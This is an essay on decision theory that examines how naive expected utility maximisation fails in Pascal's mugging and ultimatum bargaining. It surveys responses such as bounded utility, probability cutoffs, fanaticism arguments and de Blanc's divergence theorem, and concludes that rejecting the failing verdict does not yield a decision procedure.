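# Why knowing how naive expected utility maximisation fails does not give a decision procedure that avoids the failure

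## Expected utility, two ways a simple maximiser fails, and what a replacement must do

Decision theory studies how an agent, such as a person, firm or machine, should choose when it is unsure what its choices will lead to. Most work in the field starts from one rule, expected utility maximisation. For each option, the agent gives every possible outcome a number for how good it is (its utility), multiplies that number by the outcome's probability and adds up the products. It then takes the option with the highest total. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), this is the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, meaning the theory of how to choose means to one's ends, whatever those ends are.

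Two cases cause problems for the rule of maximising expected utility. In one, a stranger with a wild story persuades an agent that simply follows the rule to hand over its money. In the other, a bargaining opponent commits himself to a harsh demand and gets nearly everything from such an agent. Most people who hear these cases conclude that the agent should have refused. They may well be right, but that conclusion leaves open how the agent should choose instead, in these cases and others.

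### The rule and its axioms

If an option A has possible outcomes x₁ to xₙ with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, and u gives the utility of each outcome, then the expected utility of A is

EU(A) = p₁·u(x₁) + p₂·u(x₂) + … + pₙ·u(xₙ)

The essay *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* gives the example of an agent offered a fair coin flip in which it gains $6 on heads and loses $4 on tails. If a dollar is worth one unit of utility, accepting has an expected utility of ½ × 6 + ½ × (−4) = 1. Declining has an expected utility of 0, so the agent accepts. But utility need not be proportional to money. If the $4 is the agent's bus fare home and losing it would be as bad as −10, accepting has an expected utility of 3 − 5 = −2, and the same rule leads the agent to decline.

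The best-known argument for multiplying utilities by probabilities and adding the results comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who in 1944 laid down four conditions on an agent's preferences among gambles. Completeness requires that, of any two gambles, the agent prefers one or is indifferent. Transitivity requires that if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C. Continuity requires that if B lies between A and C in its preferences, there is some probability p at which it is indifferent between B and a gamble that yields A with probability p and C otherwise. Independence requires that if it likes A at least as much as B, it still does when both are mixed with the same chance of the same third gamble. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that any agent whose preferences meet all four conditions chooses as though it were maximising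 the expectation of some utility function. The function is unique except for its zero point and unit, which are arbitrary, as they are in the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales.

The theorem implies that an agent that does not maximise expected utility must violate at least one of the four axioms. It does not specify what the utility function should look like. An agent that cares only about its own comfort can satisfy the axioms, and so can one that counts every life equally however many there are. The axioms alone therefore do not oblige anyone to pay a mugger.

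The maximiser that fails is naive, which here means that it has three habits in addition to following the rule. It applies the rule to each choice separately, without asking which plan would serve it best across many choices. It takes its own estimates of probability and utility at face value. It also treats other people's existing commitments as fixed facts. None of these habits is part of the formula, which is why some defenders of the rule blame the habits alone for the failures.

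### Pascal's mugging

Yudkowsky (2007), in *Pascal's Mugging*, imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. The carets stand for Knuth's up-arrows, a notation for very large numbers. 3^^3 is 3 to the power 27, or 7,625,597,484,987. 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents with that many threes in it. 3^^^^3 is larger again by a margin that no ordinary comparison conveys, yet it takes only a few characters to write.

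Yudkowsky imagined an agent that uses Solomonoff induction, a formal version of Occam's razor in which a hypothesis's initial probability halves for every extra bit in the shortest program that generates it. The stranger's story is complicated, so its probability is very low. But a huge number can be written briefly, so the size of the threat adds hardly anything to the length of the program. A payoff can therefore grow far faster than its probability shrinks. Going from 10³⁰ lives to 10³⁰⁰ lives takes one more digit in the exponent, which lowers the probability by a factor of about ten while the stake grows by a factor of 10²⁷⁰.

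A simple maximiser also pays when the numbers are much smaller than Yudkowsky's. Suppose the stranger offers to save 10³⁰ lives in return for five dollars, and the agent puts the probability that he will deliver at 10⁻²⁰. The expected gain is 10⁻²⁰ × 10³⁰ = 10¹⁰ lives. If the agent would normally spend up to $5 million to save one life, five dollars is worth a millionth of a life to it, so the expected gain is 10¹⁶ times the value of the money. Even if the agent divided its probability by a billion, it would still expect to save ten lives by paying.

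The objection that the stranger might just as well kill the people because the agent paid succeeds only if the two probabilities cancel exactly, since the stakes are finite. If the probabilities differ even slightly, the difference multiplied by the stake outweighs every ordinary consideration in the calculation. A similar objection works against Pascal's original wager, where infinite rewards from rival gods are all the same size and seem to cancel.

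*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom 2009) retells the case as a dialogue, without the threat or the exotic arithmetic. An unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back ten times its contents, then two thousand times. Pascal declines because he thinks the larger repayment much less likely than the smaller, and doubts that the man has that much money. The mugger then claims magical powers and offers Pascal extra happy days of life instead. Pascal has said that his utility is unbounded and that each further happy day counts as much as the last. He puts the chance that the man has such powers and will use them as promised at one in 10 quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶). The wallet is worth one happy day to him, so an offer of 10 quadrillion days would only break even. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion, which gives an expected surplus of nearly 100 days. When Pascal begins to wonder whether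 he is confused about infinity, the mugger assures him that his powers are finite, and Pascal hands over the wallet.

A wallet is a small loss, but the argument sets no limit on what the mugger can demand. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* points out that the mugger can repeat the offer until the victim is broke, or ask him to join a cult or help bomb a building.

Yudkowsky did not think that anyone should pay. He wrote that he would "sooner question my grasp of 'rationality' than give five dollars" on such grounds. But it troubled him that he could not say what standard he was using when he judged the maximiser's answer wrong. The candidates he considered included an instinct against being exploitable by arguments that anyone could make, a dislike of plans whose most likely result is a loss, and a habit of ignoring very small probabilities. He also considered assigning lower probabilities to hypotheses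 that need a great deal of computation. That would stop the mugger, but it would also favour the view that the galaxies are tiny lights on a painted backdrop, because real galaxies would need more computation. The post ends without a solution. Yudkowsky wrote that he might have an answer if he could formalise the criterion behind his refusal, and he invited philosophers to work on the problem.

### Dividing ten dollars

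The bargaining case involves no magic or small probabilities. Two players have $10 to divide. One demands a share, and the other can only accept or refuse. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. Suppose the demander has irrevocably committed to asking for $9, and the responder knows this. A naive maximiser in the responder's position compares $1 with $0 and accepts.

Accepting the dollar is hard to fault once the demand has been made, but an opponent who foresees it can take advantage. Since this responder will accept either split, the opponent gets $9 by demanding $9 and $5 by demanding $5, so he does best to commit to demanding $9. If the responder could be relied on to reject any offer under $5, demanding $9 would get him nothing, and he would do best to demand $5. The harsh demand is therefore profitable because the responder is willing to take the dollar. The naive maximiser never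 considers this, because it starts calculating only after the demand has been made, when refusing would lose it a dollar and gain it nothing.

Skyrms (2014), in *Fairness and commitment*, argues that the demander has the advantage because he is committed, with one move and no chance to revise it. If the responder could commit to accepting no less than a minimum share, and make this known beforehand, he would in effect be giving the ultimatum and would gain the advantage. Skyrms illustrates the value of a binding commitment with the doomsday machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove*. After an attack, its builders would be better off disabling it, and an enemy who expected this would not be deterred. They therefore build it so that tampering triggers it.

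Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, describes the general type as agents that choose purely by expected consequences and ignore how their options came about, including whether someone arranged those options to pressure them. Such agents predictably give in to credible threats. He allows that such an agent will still refuse to give a school bully its lunch money if paying today would bring more bullying tomorrow. Reputation protects it in repeated dealings with modest stakes, but does little in a single encounter or when the threatened harm outweighs everything a reputation is worth.

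The two failures are different enough that a remedy for one may not fix the other. A limit on how much any outcome can count would stop the mugger, but it would not change a choice between one dollar and none. A policy of never giving in to threats would deal with Yudkowsky's stranger and the demand for $9, but not with Bostrom's mugger, who only makes an attractive offer.

### Why a verdict is not a procedure

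"Refuse the mugger" is a verdict on one case, whereas a decision procedure returns a choice for every problem in its domain. Many procedures give that verdict but differ from one another on nearly every other problem.

Take a more ordinary problem. Each of 100 million people faces a one-in-ten-million risk of death, and a public authority can remove the risk for $20 million. The expected number of deaths is ten. An authority that would spend up to $5 million to save a life values the measure at $50 million, so a plain maximiser pays. The risk can take two forms, however. The 100 million risks may be separate, as with a rare reaction to a medicine, in which case about ten people will die and the chance that at least one does is above 99.99 per cent. Or there may be one shared risk, say of a catastrophe that kills all 100 million or nobody. Now consider three rules that might replace plain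 maximisation:

| Rule | Mugger's offer | Separate risks | One shared risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap: no outcome counts for more than a billion lives | Refuse | Pay | Pay |
| Personal cutoff: ignore any chance below one in a million that a given person lives or dies | Refuse | Do not pay | Do not pay |
| Total cutoff: ignore any total number of deaths or rescues with a probability below one in a million | Refuse | Pay | Do not pay |

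Under the cap, the mugger's 10³⁰ lives count as a billion, and a 10⁻²⁰ chance of a billion lives is worth a few thousandths of a cent. The cap doesn't affect the authority's problem, which lies far below it. The personal cutoff removes a one-in-ten-million risk however many people face it. The total cutoff keeps the separate risks, because a toll of around ten deaths is very likely, but removes the shared catastrophe. No two of the rules agree on both forms of the risk. This disagreement can't be inferred from the mugger case, where they all agree.

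All three resemble proposals in the literature. Some philosophers want utility to have an upper limit. Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, would count very small probabilities as zero "regardless of the utilities associated with those possibilities". The essay *Expected Value Fanaticism* discusses further responses, including discounting based on what the agent knows, and a rule that rejects an option only when some alternative is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some. Someone who is sure only that Pascal should keep his wallet has no reason yet to prefer any one of these proposals to another.

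The same is true of the ten dollars. Three responders whose minimums are $2, $5 and $9 all turn down the single dollar. If the offer is $4, the first accepts and the other two refuse and get nothing. If a responder and a demander both insist on $9, neither gets anything.

People may not need a decision procedure at all. Schwitzgebel (2024), in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool*, argues that formal decision theory is a tool that breaks when values are huge, and that people can set it aside without being irrational, as they have for almost all of human history. This seems right for a sensible person in a dark alley, and it may be the best advice available. But the person still has to judge when the tool has broken. Ten billion expected lives is a warning sign, while ten expected deaths among 100 million people presumably is not, and Schwitzgebel's advice does not by itself draw the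 line between them. The problem is harder for artificial agents, which Yudkowsky had in mind when he raised it. A person can use common sense to dismiss the mugger, but a chip has none with which to check the program it runs, so its designers have to build in whatever judgement they want it to use.

### Three grades of immunity

A procedure can avoid a failure more or less thoroughly. At a minimum, it gets the original case right, so that Pascal keeps his wallet or the responder turns down the dollar. Almost any patch achieves this, including the rule "never pay strangers who claim magical powers", which gives no guidance on public health.

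A better replacement also gets the right answer when the structure of a case stays the same but the numbers grow. *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell, 2022) continues Bostrom's dialogue by adding a friend, Arnauld, who advises Pascal to correct for his own errors in judging tiny probabilities. On one set of assumptions, Pascal should shrink an estimate of 10⁻¹² by a factor of 225. He then refuses a mugger whose offer looks a hundred times better than keeping his wallet, but pays one whose offer looks a thousand times better. Scale also matters in bargaining. Someone may refuse $1 out of $10 because they would rather lose a dollar than be pushed around. If the pot is $10 million, the same share is $1 million, which the same person may well take.

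To earn the highest grade, a procedure must withstand a case designed by someone who knows how it works. Arnauld warns of a gang that asks its victims for their utility function and their probability that the gang is honest, and only then names a reward large enough to persuade them. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* describes a more elaborate trap. A friend announces that he treats any probability of one in twenty or less as zero. You offer him a game with a twenty-sided die, in which you pay him a penny on 1 to 19 and he pays you a fortune on 20. By his rule he cannot lose, so he keeps playing until the 20 comes up. Lowering the cutoff to one in n does not help, because you can use a die with n sides. The friend can escape by applying his cutoff to the whole evening's play, since the chance of at least one 20 passes a half by the fourteenth roll. But that changes his procedure, and someone can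 then try to design a case against the new one.

A designer may also work around the reasons people give for refusing. In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a mugger in a pub asks for a pint. He claims no magic and argues from plausible facts about the long-term future and realistic, though minute, probabilities that an everyday act will affect it. An agent that refused Bostrom's mugger only because the Seventh Dimension is absurd has no ready answer to this one. In the bargaining case, the designer is an opponent who knows how the responder handles commitments and commits sooner. This can turn into a commitment race, in which each side gains by committing before it learns what the other has done.

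An agent can easily make itself safe from every mugger and bully by never paying for anything and never accepting any division, but it then goes without insurance, vaccines and trade. A replacement has to resist the designed case and still give sensible answers to problems like the authority's.

We must also specify whether the replacement is a standard of right choice or a decision procedure. A standard determines which option is correct, even if no one can work it out, while a procedure is something an agent can run with the time and information it has. In chess, "make the move that leads to the best result against perfect play" is a faultless standard, but a player with limited time can't use it to choose a move. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) draws a related distinction between a theory of how good an uncertain prospect is and the further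 claim that one ought to choose the best prospect. Russell's two friends distinguish what an agent ought to do given the real strength of its evidence from what it should plan to do given its possibly poor estimate of that strength.

A defender of expected utility can therefore keep it as the standard and still recommend a procedure that rejects most muggers' offers, because nobody can tell a probability of 10⁻¹⁶ from one of 10⁻¹⁹. That defence fails when an offer is so large that paying has the highest expected utility even after every correction. Then either Pascal should pay or the standard is wrong. In the ten-dollar case, the question is whether the standard applies to individual choices or to policies. Refusing a single offer of a dollar makes the responder a dollar poorer, but a settled and well-known policy of refusing may make it several dollars richer.

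## The view that the rule is right and only its use was naive

A defender of expected utility can say that the maximiser in these stories lost because it had a poor model of its situation. It ignored later rounds, later muggers, or that a dollar benefits a rich person less than a poor one. The defender can go further and say that if paying still has the higher expected utility after the agent corrects these mistakes, the agent should pay.

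### Staking everything on a good bet

A gambler can bet as much of her money as she likes on a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time. On heads she gets back twice her stake, and on tails she loses it. If she stakes everything each round, her expected wealth is multiplied by 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 per round, so after twenty rounds it is 1.2²⁰, or about 38, times what she started with. But she has any money left only if she wins every round, and the chance of that is 0.6²⁰, or about 1 in 27,000. The average of 38 comes entirely from that case, in which she ends up with about a million times her starting wealth.

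Whether she has made a mistake depends on what money is worth to her. Suppose her utility is the logarithm of her wealth, so that each doubling adds the same amount. If she stakes a fraction f of her money, her expected gain in utility is

0.6·ln(1 + f) + 0.4·ln(1 − f)

The expected logarithm of her wealth is highest when 0.6/(1 + f) = 0.4/(1 − f), which gives f = 0.2. She should therefore stake 20 per cent of her current money in each round, a policy gamblers call the Kelly criterion. The most likely result is twelve wins and eight losses, which leaves her with about one and a half times her original money. She never stakes everything, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

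The forum post *A Comment on Expected Utility Theory* reports a poll in which over 85 per cent of people preferred a certain $250,000 to a 10 per cent chance of $10 million. Its writer concluded that the rule suits only games played many times. Commenters replied that he had confused dollars with utility. For someone with $50,000 and logarithmic utility, the certain sum has much higher expected utility. One commenter added that the rule also handles the risk of ruin, provided that you "include the full dynamics of the situation in your model". In a coin-flipping game he had analysed, a player who looks one step ahead almost always wins nothing, while one who plans the whole game reaches the maximum over 94 per cent of the time.

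A smaller game shows that the gain comes from following the same rule with a better model. The gambler has $100 and three rounds, and the game stops if she reaches $200. If she looks only one round ahead and counts every dollar equally, she stakes everything and has a 60 per cent chance of reaching $200. If she plans for all three rounds, she can stake $50 in each of the first two and whatever she has left in the third. She then reaches $200 if she wins two of the three flips, so her chance rises to 64.8 per cent.

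Without the ceiling, however, planning ahead doesn't change what a gambler who values every dollar equally should do. She should stake everything in the last round, since that multiplies her expected wealth by 1.2. Each dollar she holds before that round is therefore worth $1.20 to her, however many she has, so she faces the same choice in the round before it and in every earlier round. If staking everything twenty times is wrong, it is because she misjudged what money is worth to her, since she made no mistake in modelling the game.

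Logarithmic utility is a good answer for money, but less good for a charity, whose trustees can't easily say that the thousandth life they save matters less than the first. It also doesn't prevent Pascal's mugging. An agent with $1,000 who thinks there is a 10⁻²⁰ probability that the mugger will keep his promise will still pay him five dollars if the promised sum has a little over 200 quadrillion digits. That sum is absurdly large, but still far smaller than the 3^^^^3 in Yudkowsky's example.

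### The next mugger

The maximiser in the mugging cases also forgot that paying one mugger may attract others. Suppose a stranger makes a threat of the same size and probability as the earlier offer, so that refusing him leads to 10¹⁰ expected deaths. Suppose also that paying him would bring ten more such threats, of which the agent could afford to meet only five, and that refusing would bring none. Paying would avert 10¹⁰ expected deaths now but lead to five times as many later, so a plain maximiser who counted the later threats would refuse.

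Deterrence works here because the future threats are as large as the present one. If the agent counts only the money it stands to lose, deterrence is far too weak. For an agent that would spend $5 million to save a life, losing a million dollars to later muggers is as bad as losing a fifth of a life, while refusing the present mugger forgoes ten billion expected lives. Bostrom's mugger also makes an offer and threatens nobody. If each offer really is worth ten billion expected lives for five dollars, the agent should welcome more of them. Its only worry is that it might spend its money on this mugger and miss a more credible one.

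Deterrence also doesn't help with a single offer that nobody observes. If the mugger will never come back and no one will hear that he succeeded, paying him attracts no other muggers, and the agent has to decide on the merits of the offer alone. If the agent refuses because it doubts that the meeting is private, its refusal depends on comparing two tiny probabilities, that the mugger is honest and that other muggers are listening, each multiplied by an enormous stake. Deterrence doesn't help the ten-dollar responder in a private, one-off encounter either.

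Agents are also limited in how much they can model. Another commenter on the same post points out that an agent strictly applying the theory would choose once, at the beginning of time, what to do in all possible futures, and adds that "nobody has ever or will ever do this". An agent with an incomplete model still has to choose, and the advice to model more includes no way to determine when it has modelled enough.

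### Accepting the gamble

Wilkinson (2022), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, accepts the maximiser's conclusion, at least for moral choices. In his main example, a donor has $2,000 to spend on one of two options. Bednets will certainly save one person from malaria. Research into computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter, will have a tiny chance of allowing infinitely many blissful lives in the distant future. Wilkinson argues that the research is the better option. He defends a general claim, which he calls fanaticism and others call recklessness: for any probability ε above zero and any finite value v, there is a finite value V large enough that a chance ε of V, and otherwise nothing, is better than v for certain.

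Wilkinson admits that he finds his conclusion counterintuitive, but he doesn't trust that intuition. Jurors in one experiment were as likely to convict on a fingerprint match with a false-positive rate of one in 100 as on one with a rate of one in a million. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophic loss. These are real errors, but experience can teach people the consequences of ignoring a 1 per cent risk. Nobody has a record of outcomes to learn from for risks of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, so it is hard to say that intuition has failed there too. Some of Wilkinson's own arguments also rely on intuitions about tiny differences in probability.

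Monton, who would count very small probabilities as zero, objects that people live only once and can't rely on their gambles working out in the long run. A chance of 10⁻¹⁶ comes up about once in 10¹⁶ attempts, which would take over 300 million years at one attempt a second. Wilkinson concedes that this has some force when people choose for their own benefit. But how well the world goes depends on countless agents, and if all of them maximise expected value, some of their unlikely gambles will succeed. In the repeated bet, for example, if a million gamblers each stake everything for twenty rounds, about 37 survive, with some 38 million stakes between them. A lone gambler would almost certainly lose everything, but a movement that pooled its winnings would probably come out ahead. However, the gamblers' coins land independently, whereas a million donors to positronium research would all depend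 on the same fact about the structure of the universe, and would all fail if that fact were unfavourable.

Wilkinson doesn't assume in his positive arguments that agents should maximise expected value. He assumes that the value of an outcome is the total value of all the lives in it, that "better than" is transitive, and that stochastic dominance holds. Stochastic dominance is the principle that one gamble is better than another if it is at least as likely to reach each level of value and more likely to reach some.

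Wilkinson begins with an argument he credits to Nick Beckstead, which uses a chain of gambles. Saving one life for certain seems worse than saving 10¹⁰ lives with a probability of 0.999999. That in turn seems worse than saving vastly more lives with a probability of 0.999999². If each step is an improvement, transitivity makes the last gamble better than the first. After about 37 million steps, the probability of saving anyone is below the 10⁻¹⁶ that Pascal assigned to the mugger's promise in Bostrom's example. Wilkinson grants that an opponent can reject one of the steps and may find that easier than accepting the conclusion.

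His next argument is that refusing such gambles has further implausible implications. Suppose an agent would not give up 1,000 certain lives for a one-in-a-billion chance of saving any number of lives, however large. If it would give up one certain life for such a chance, then multiplying every outcome in that choice by 1,000 reverses its preference, although each life counts equally and the odds are the same. If it would not give up even the smallest certain benefit, then there is a sharp break somewhere between one in a billion and certainty. There must be two probabilities, as close together as you like, such that the lower chance of saving a galaxy full of people is no better than the higher chance of sparing someone a headache.

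Wilkinson finds both results absurd, but the first seems easier to accept. Someone can agree that every life adds the same value and still think it reasonable to risk one life, but not a thousand, on a long shot.

### Ancient Egypt and the Indus Valley

That position faces a problem about the past. If the value of an outcome is a total over all of space and time, it includes the lives of the ancient Egyptians. Nothing we do now can change those lives, so it seems they should have no bearing on our choices. Wilkinson argues that anyone who rejects recklessness must still let those lives affect their choices.

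Other lives, past and present, most clearly affect the decisions of an agent whose utility rises more and more slowly with total value. Suppose the trustees of a fund that can save 1,000 lives are offered the 60 per cent bet, and they apply logarithmic utility to the total value of the world. If the total included no other lives, they would stake 20 per cent of the fund, as the gambler did. If the other lives are worth ten billion, they should be willing to stake 20 per cent of ten billion. That is far more than they have, so they stake the whole fund. Their decision therefore depends on how many people lived good lives in ancient Egypt, and logarithmic utility no longer protects the fund from ruin as it protected the gambler.

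An agent can avoid this by insisting that adding the same fixed value to every outcome never changes a ranking. But then its uncertainty about Egypt can make the difference. Call the unknown value of past events B, and suppose that it is independent of the present choice. The agent can have v for certain or a chance ε of V. For any level u, we can ask which option is more likely to bring the world's total up to u. The certain benefit makes the difference if B falls short of u by no more than v. The gamble makes the difference if B falls short by no more than V and the gamble pays off. So the gamble is at least as likely to reach u if

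ε × Pr(B is short of u by V or less) ≥ Pr(B is short of u by v or less)

When B is spread widely enough and V is large enough, this holds for every u, so the gamble is better by stochastic dominance. If the choice is between one life for certain and a one-in-a-thousand chance of very many, B is spread widely enough when it follows a Cauchy distribution (a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails) with a scale of 1,000 lives. The agent who rejected the gamble when it knew about Egypt must therefore accept it when it is sufficiently unsure.

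This looks worse in the case of the Indus Valley, a Bronze Age civilisation that archaeologists know less about than Egypt. Suppose B is the unknown value of the lives lived there. The agent could spend years on research to find out B. It already knows that, whatever value it finds, it will conclude that the gamble is no better than the certain benefit. Yet until it has done the research, it has to rank the gamble higher.

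This is Wilkinson's strongest argument, because it doesn't depend on intuitions about how large a prize makes up for a small fall in probability. How often the problem arises is less clear. At Pascal's odds of 10⁻¹⁶, the same formula requires a Cauchy distribution with a scale of 10¹⁶ lives, far more than the number of people who have ever lived. Wilkinson accepts that an agent may know enough about Egypt to escape the problem. He cites an argument by the philosopher Christian Tarsney that our uncertainty about the number of inhabited planets is wide enough for the problem to arise at probabilities down to at least one in a billion, and probably lower. Tarsney later argues in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (2023) that the intuitions against recklessness are untenable in their full generality.

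The argument also needs a limited premise. *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) criticised the broader claim that unaffected events never matter, which conflicts with Wilkinson's other commitments. In *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson accepts the criticism and restricts the claim to events that are statistically independent of the options, as ancient history usually is. He notes that the restricted premise and stochastic dominance together yield almost every verdict of plain expected value maximisation. Anyone who accepts both must be neutral about risk wherever moral value is at stake, so the trustees must stake the whole fund for all twenty rounds. A defender who escaped ruin by appealing to logarithmic utility can't also use Wilkinson's argument, unless the stakes are only money.

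### A mugging without magic

Kaczmarek, in *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, tries to show that accepting recklessness doesn't mean paying every mugger. He compares a shifty man, who promises to save a quadrillion people in another dimension by magic, with a warlord who is withholding medicine from millions of children. She offers to release the medicine in exchange for your pocket change if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn seven days from now. Even if the two offers have the same expected value, Kaczmarek would refuse the man's and accept the warlord's.

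Kaczmarek distinguishes outlandish outcomes from merely improbable ones by the models of the world that each requires. Snow in Los Angeles and a run of ten heads are improbable, but they fit what we already believe about the weather and coins. Rescue by magic is outlandish because it happens only on models that, taken together, we hardly believe at all. He says that a rational agent may ignore outlandish outcomes, however large the promised reward.

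This describes very well how people react to the two offers, but it creates a problem for the argument for recklessness. If the two prizes are equally valuable and equally probable, stochastic dominance makes the two gambles equally good. Kaczmarek would have to say that an agent may refuse one of two equally good gambles but not the other, or give up stochastic dominance, which Wilkinson relies on. He also notes a difficulty with his own view. If an agent may ignore outlandish outcomes but doesn't have to, it may ignore the better of two outlandish bets and take the worse one. Requiring agents to ignore all outlandish outcomes would solve this, but he leans towards leaving people free to take a chance on magic.

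Kaczmarek expects his principle to limit the size of the warlord's lie, because our understanding of the world sets a ceiling on what one person can do, but he doesn't claim that it stops every swindle. The mugger in *Pascal’s Mugger Strikes Again* stays below that ceiling. He tells a descendant of Pascal that a secret organisation is about to release a plague that will kill everyone. He says that the brewery supplying the pub they are in also develops vaccines and is £2 short on its electricity bill. If Pascal buys him a pint, the vaccine will be ready in time. Pascal thinks there is a one-in-a-billion chance that the plague is real and, if it is, a one-in-a-million chance that the pint will make the difference, which gives a combined chance of one in a quadrillion. But ten quadrillion people could live on Earth before it becomes uninhabitable, so the pint saves ten expected lives. Pascal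 objects that humanity is 99 per cent likely to die out early anyway, but this only reduces the figure to a tenth of a life, and he buys the pint.

The mugger then tells Pascal that he will be mugged for the rest of his life by the future of humanity. If Pascal drives to one shop, the mugger says, he will pass a diplomatic building and might crash into an envoy who is about to prevent a nuclear war. Pascal replies that the other shop has bright orange packaging, which might put some future leader in a rash mood. The mugger agrees that anyone can invent such stories about any action, but points out that Pascal can ignore them only if they cancel exactly, as with Yudkowsky's stranger. Pascal might even have to commit murder if the calculation favoured it.

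Deterrence doesn't help here, because there is nobody to deter. Better modelling makes things worse, because a fuller model of a trip to the shops contains more routes to catastrophe. Someone who agrees with Wilkinson can accept all this and say that the safer shop is still the better choice, but Pascal cannot find out which shop is safer. If he wants to keep his £2, he has to dispute the probabilities. At $5 million a life, a tenth of a life is worth $500,000, so keeping the money is right only if he overestimated the chance that the pint will save humanity by a factor of more than 100,000. He may well have, since he made up both figures on the spot and the rule he follows doesn't determine what they should have been.

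## Keeping the rule and repairing its inputs: bounded utilities and corrected probabilities

Expected utility has two inputs, utilities and probabilities, and someone who wants to keep the rule can correct either. Pascal can doubt that ten quadrillion future people matter ten quadrillion times as much as one, or that a pint has a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of saving them. Mathematicians began correcting the utilities almost three hundred years ago. Their best-known correction solved the puzzle they were working on but failed for a version with larger prizes.

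### Bernoulli's logarithm and Menger's prizes

In the St Petersburg game, a player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If that happens on toss n, she wins 2ⁿ dollars. Her expected winnings are

½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

This sum grows without limit, so an agent that values each dollar equally should pay any price to play. Yet it will win $4 or less three times in four. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* traces the puzzle to a 1713 letter by Nicolaus Bernoulli.

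His cousin Daniel Bernoulli published a solution in 1738. He proposed that the utility of money is its logarithm. If we count only the prize and ignore the money the player already has, her expected utility is

½ × ln 2 + ¼ × ln 4 + ⅛ × ln 8 + … = ln 2 × (1/2 + 2/4 + 3/8 + …) = 2 × ln 2 = ln 4

The game is therefore worth the same to her as $4 for certain. A secondary problem, which an older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes, is that the logarithm makes $1,024 only ten times as valuable as $2, which seems too little.

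In 1934 the mathematician Karl Menger kept the coin and the logarithm but raised the prizes to e^(2ⁿ) dollars. They start at $7.39, $54.60 and $2,981, and by the fifth toss they have reached about $79 trillion. The logarithm of each prize is now 2ⁿ, so the expected utility is

½ × ln e² + ¼ × ln e⁴ + ⅛ × ln e⁸ + … = ½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

and the infinite sum has returned.

*Menger 1934 revisited* (Peters, 2011) argues that Menger overlooked a second infinity. Logarithmic utility falls to minus infinity as wealth reaches zero, so a player with this utility never spends her last dollar on a ticket, whatever the prizes. In Menger's version of the game, a player with wealth w wins w × e^(2ⁿ) − w, which is at least $6,389 if she has $1,000. She will buy a ticket at any price below $1,000, and *The time resolution of the St. Petersburg paradox* (2010) points out that many normal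 people would do the same, since they are sure to come out ahead.

Jayanth Varma replies that Menger's proof works if the player chooses between the game and a sure reward, because then she pays nothing and the second infinity never arises. In *St. Petersburg, Menger and slippery infinities*, the sure reward is a trillion dollars. A player with $1,000 and logarithmic utility would turn it down to play the game, although she has a 15-in-16 chance of winning less than $9 billion. Varma's reply seems right, and Peters's point wouldn't help against a mugger in any case, because paying a mugger who asks for five dollars wouldn't bring the agent close to losing all her money.

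Menger's method works against every utility function that has no upper limit. For each n there is some prize worth at least 2ⁿ units of utility, and the organiser can attach that prize to toss n. Gabriel Cramer suggested in a 1728 letter that utility might be the square root of money, but prizes of 4ⁿ dollars then give the game infinite expected utility. Menger's method doesn't work against another proposal in the letter, that beyond ten or twenty million coins, more money would give Cramer no more pleasure. Suppose he values every coin equally up to 2²⁴ coins, or about 17 million, and places no value on any beyond that. In his version of the game, where the prizes start at one coin, the first 24 tosses contribute half a coin each and the later ones together contribute one, so the game is worth 13 coins. An organiser who raises the prizes can increase this figure, but never beyond 2²⁴.

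### De Blanc's theorem

In an argument reported by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alan Hájek and Michael Smithson claim that the St Petersburg problem spreads to other choices, even for an agent who doubts that any casino could pay the prizes. If the agent gives any probability above zero to some casino being able to pay, then entering that casino has infinite expected utility. So does anything else that might lead to a game there, including staying at home in case an invitation arrives.

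De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, proved that an agent much like the one in Yudkowsky's post has this problem with every new action. The agent sends numbers to an unknown environment, which returns a number for each, and it has tried finitely many inputs so far. De Blanc assumes that the agent gives a positive probability to every computable function (one that a program can calculate) that fits the results, and that these probabilities fall no faster than some positive computable function as the agent goes down the list of programs. The agent's utility depends on the number returned, and the size of that utility grows without limit, at least as fast as some unbounded computable function.

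The proof compares how fast utilities grow with how fast probabilities shrink. Let B(n) be the largest output that any of the first n programs gives for an input the agent hasn't tried. No program can calculate B, and B exceeds every computable function infinitely often. De Blanc uses these programs to construct hypotheses that fit the agent's data and whose utilities are as large as B in absolute value. Their probabilities shrink only at a computable rate, so infinitely many of them have a utility larger, in absolute value, than one divided by their probability. Each of these contributes a term of at least 1 in absolute value to the expected utility of trying the input, so the sum can't converge.

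This is worse than paying a mugger. If all the utilities are positive, every untried action has infinite expected utility, and paying ties with refusing. If some are negative, the expected utility may be undefined. The Pasadena game, which Harris Nover and Hájek devised, has a milder form of this problem. Its prizes alternate between gains and losses, and their contributions to the expected utility are 1 − ½ + ⅓ − ¼ + …, which sums to about 0.69. Adding the same terms in a different order can give half that, or any other total. In de Blanc's case no order gives a finite total, because the terms don't shrink towards zero.

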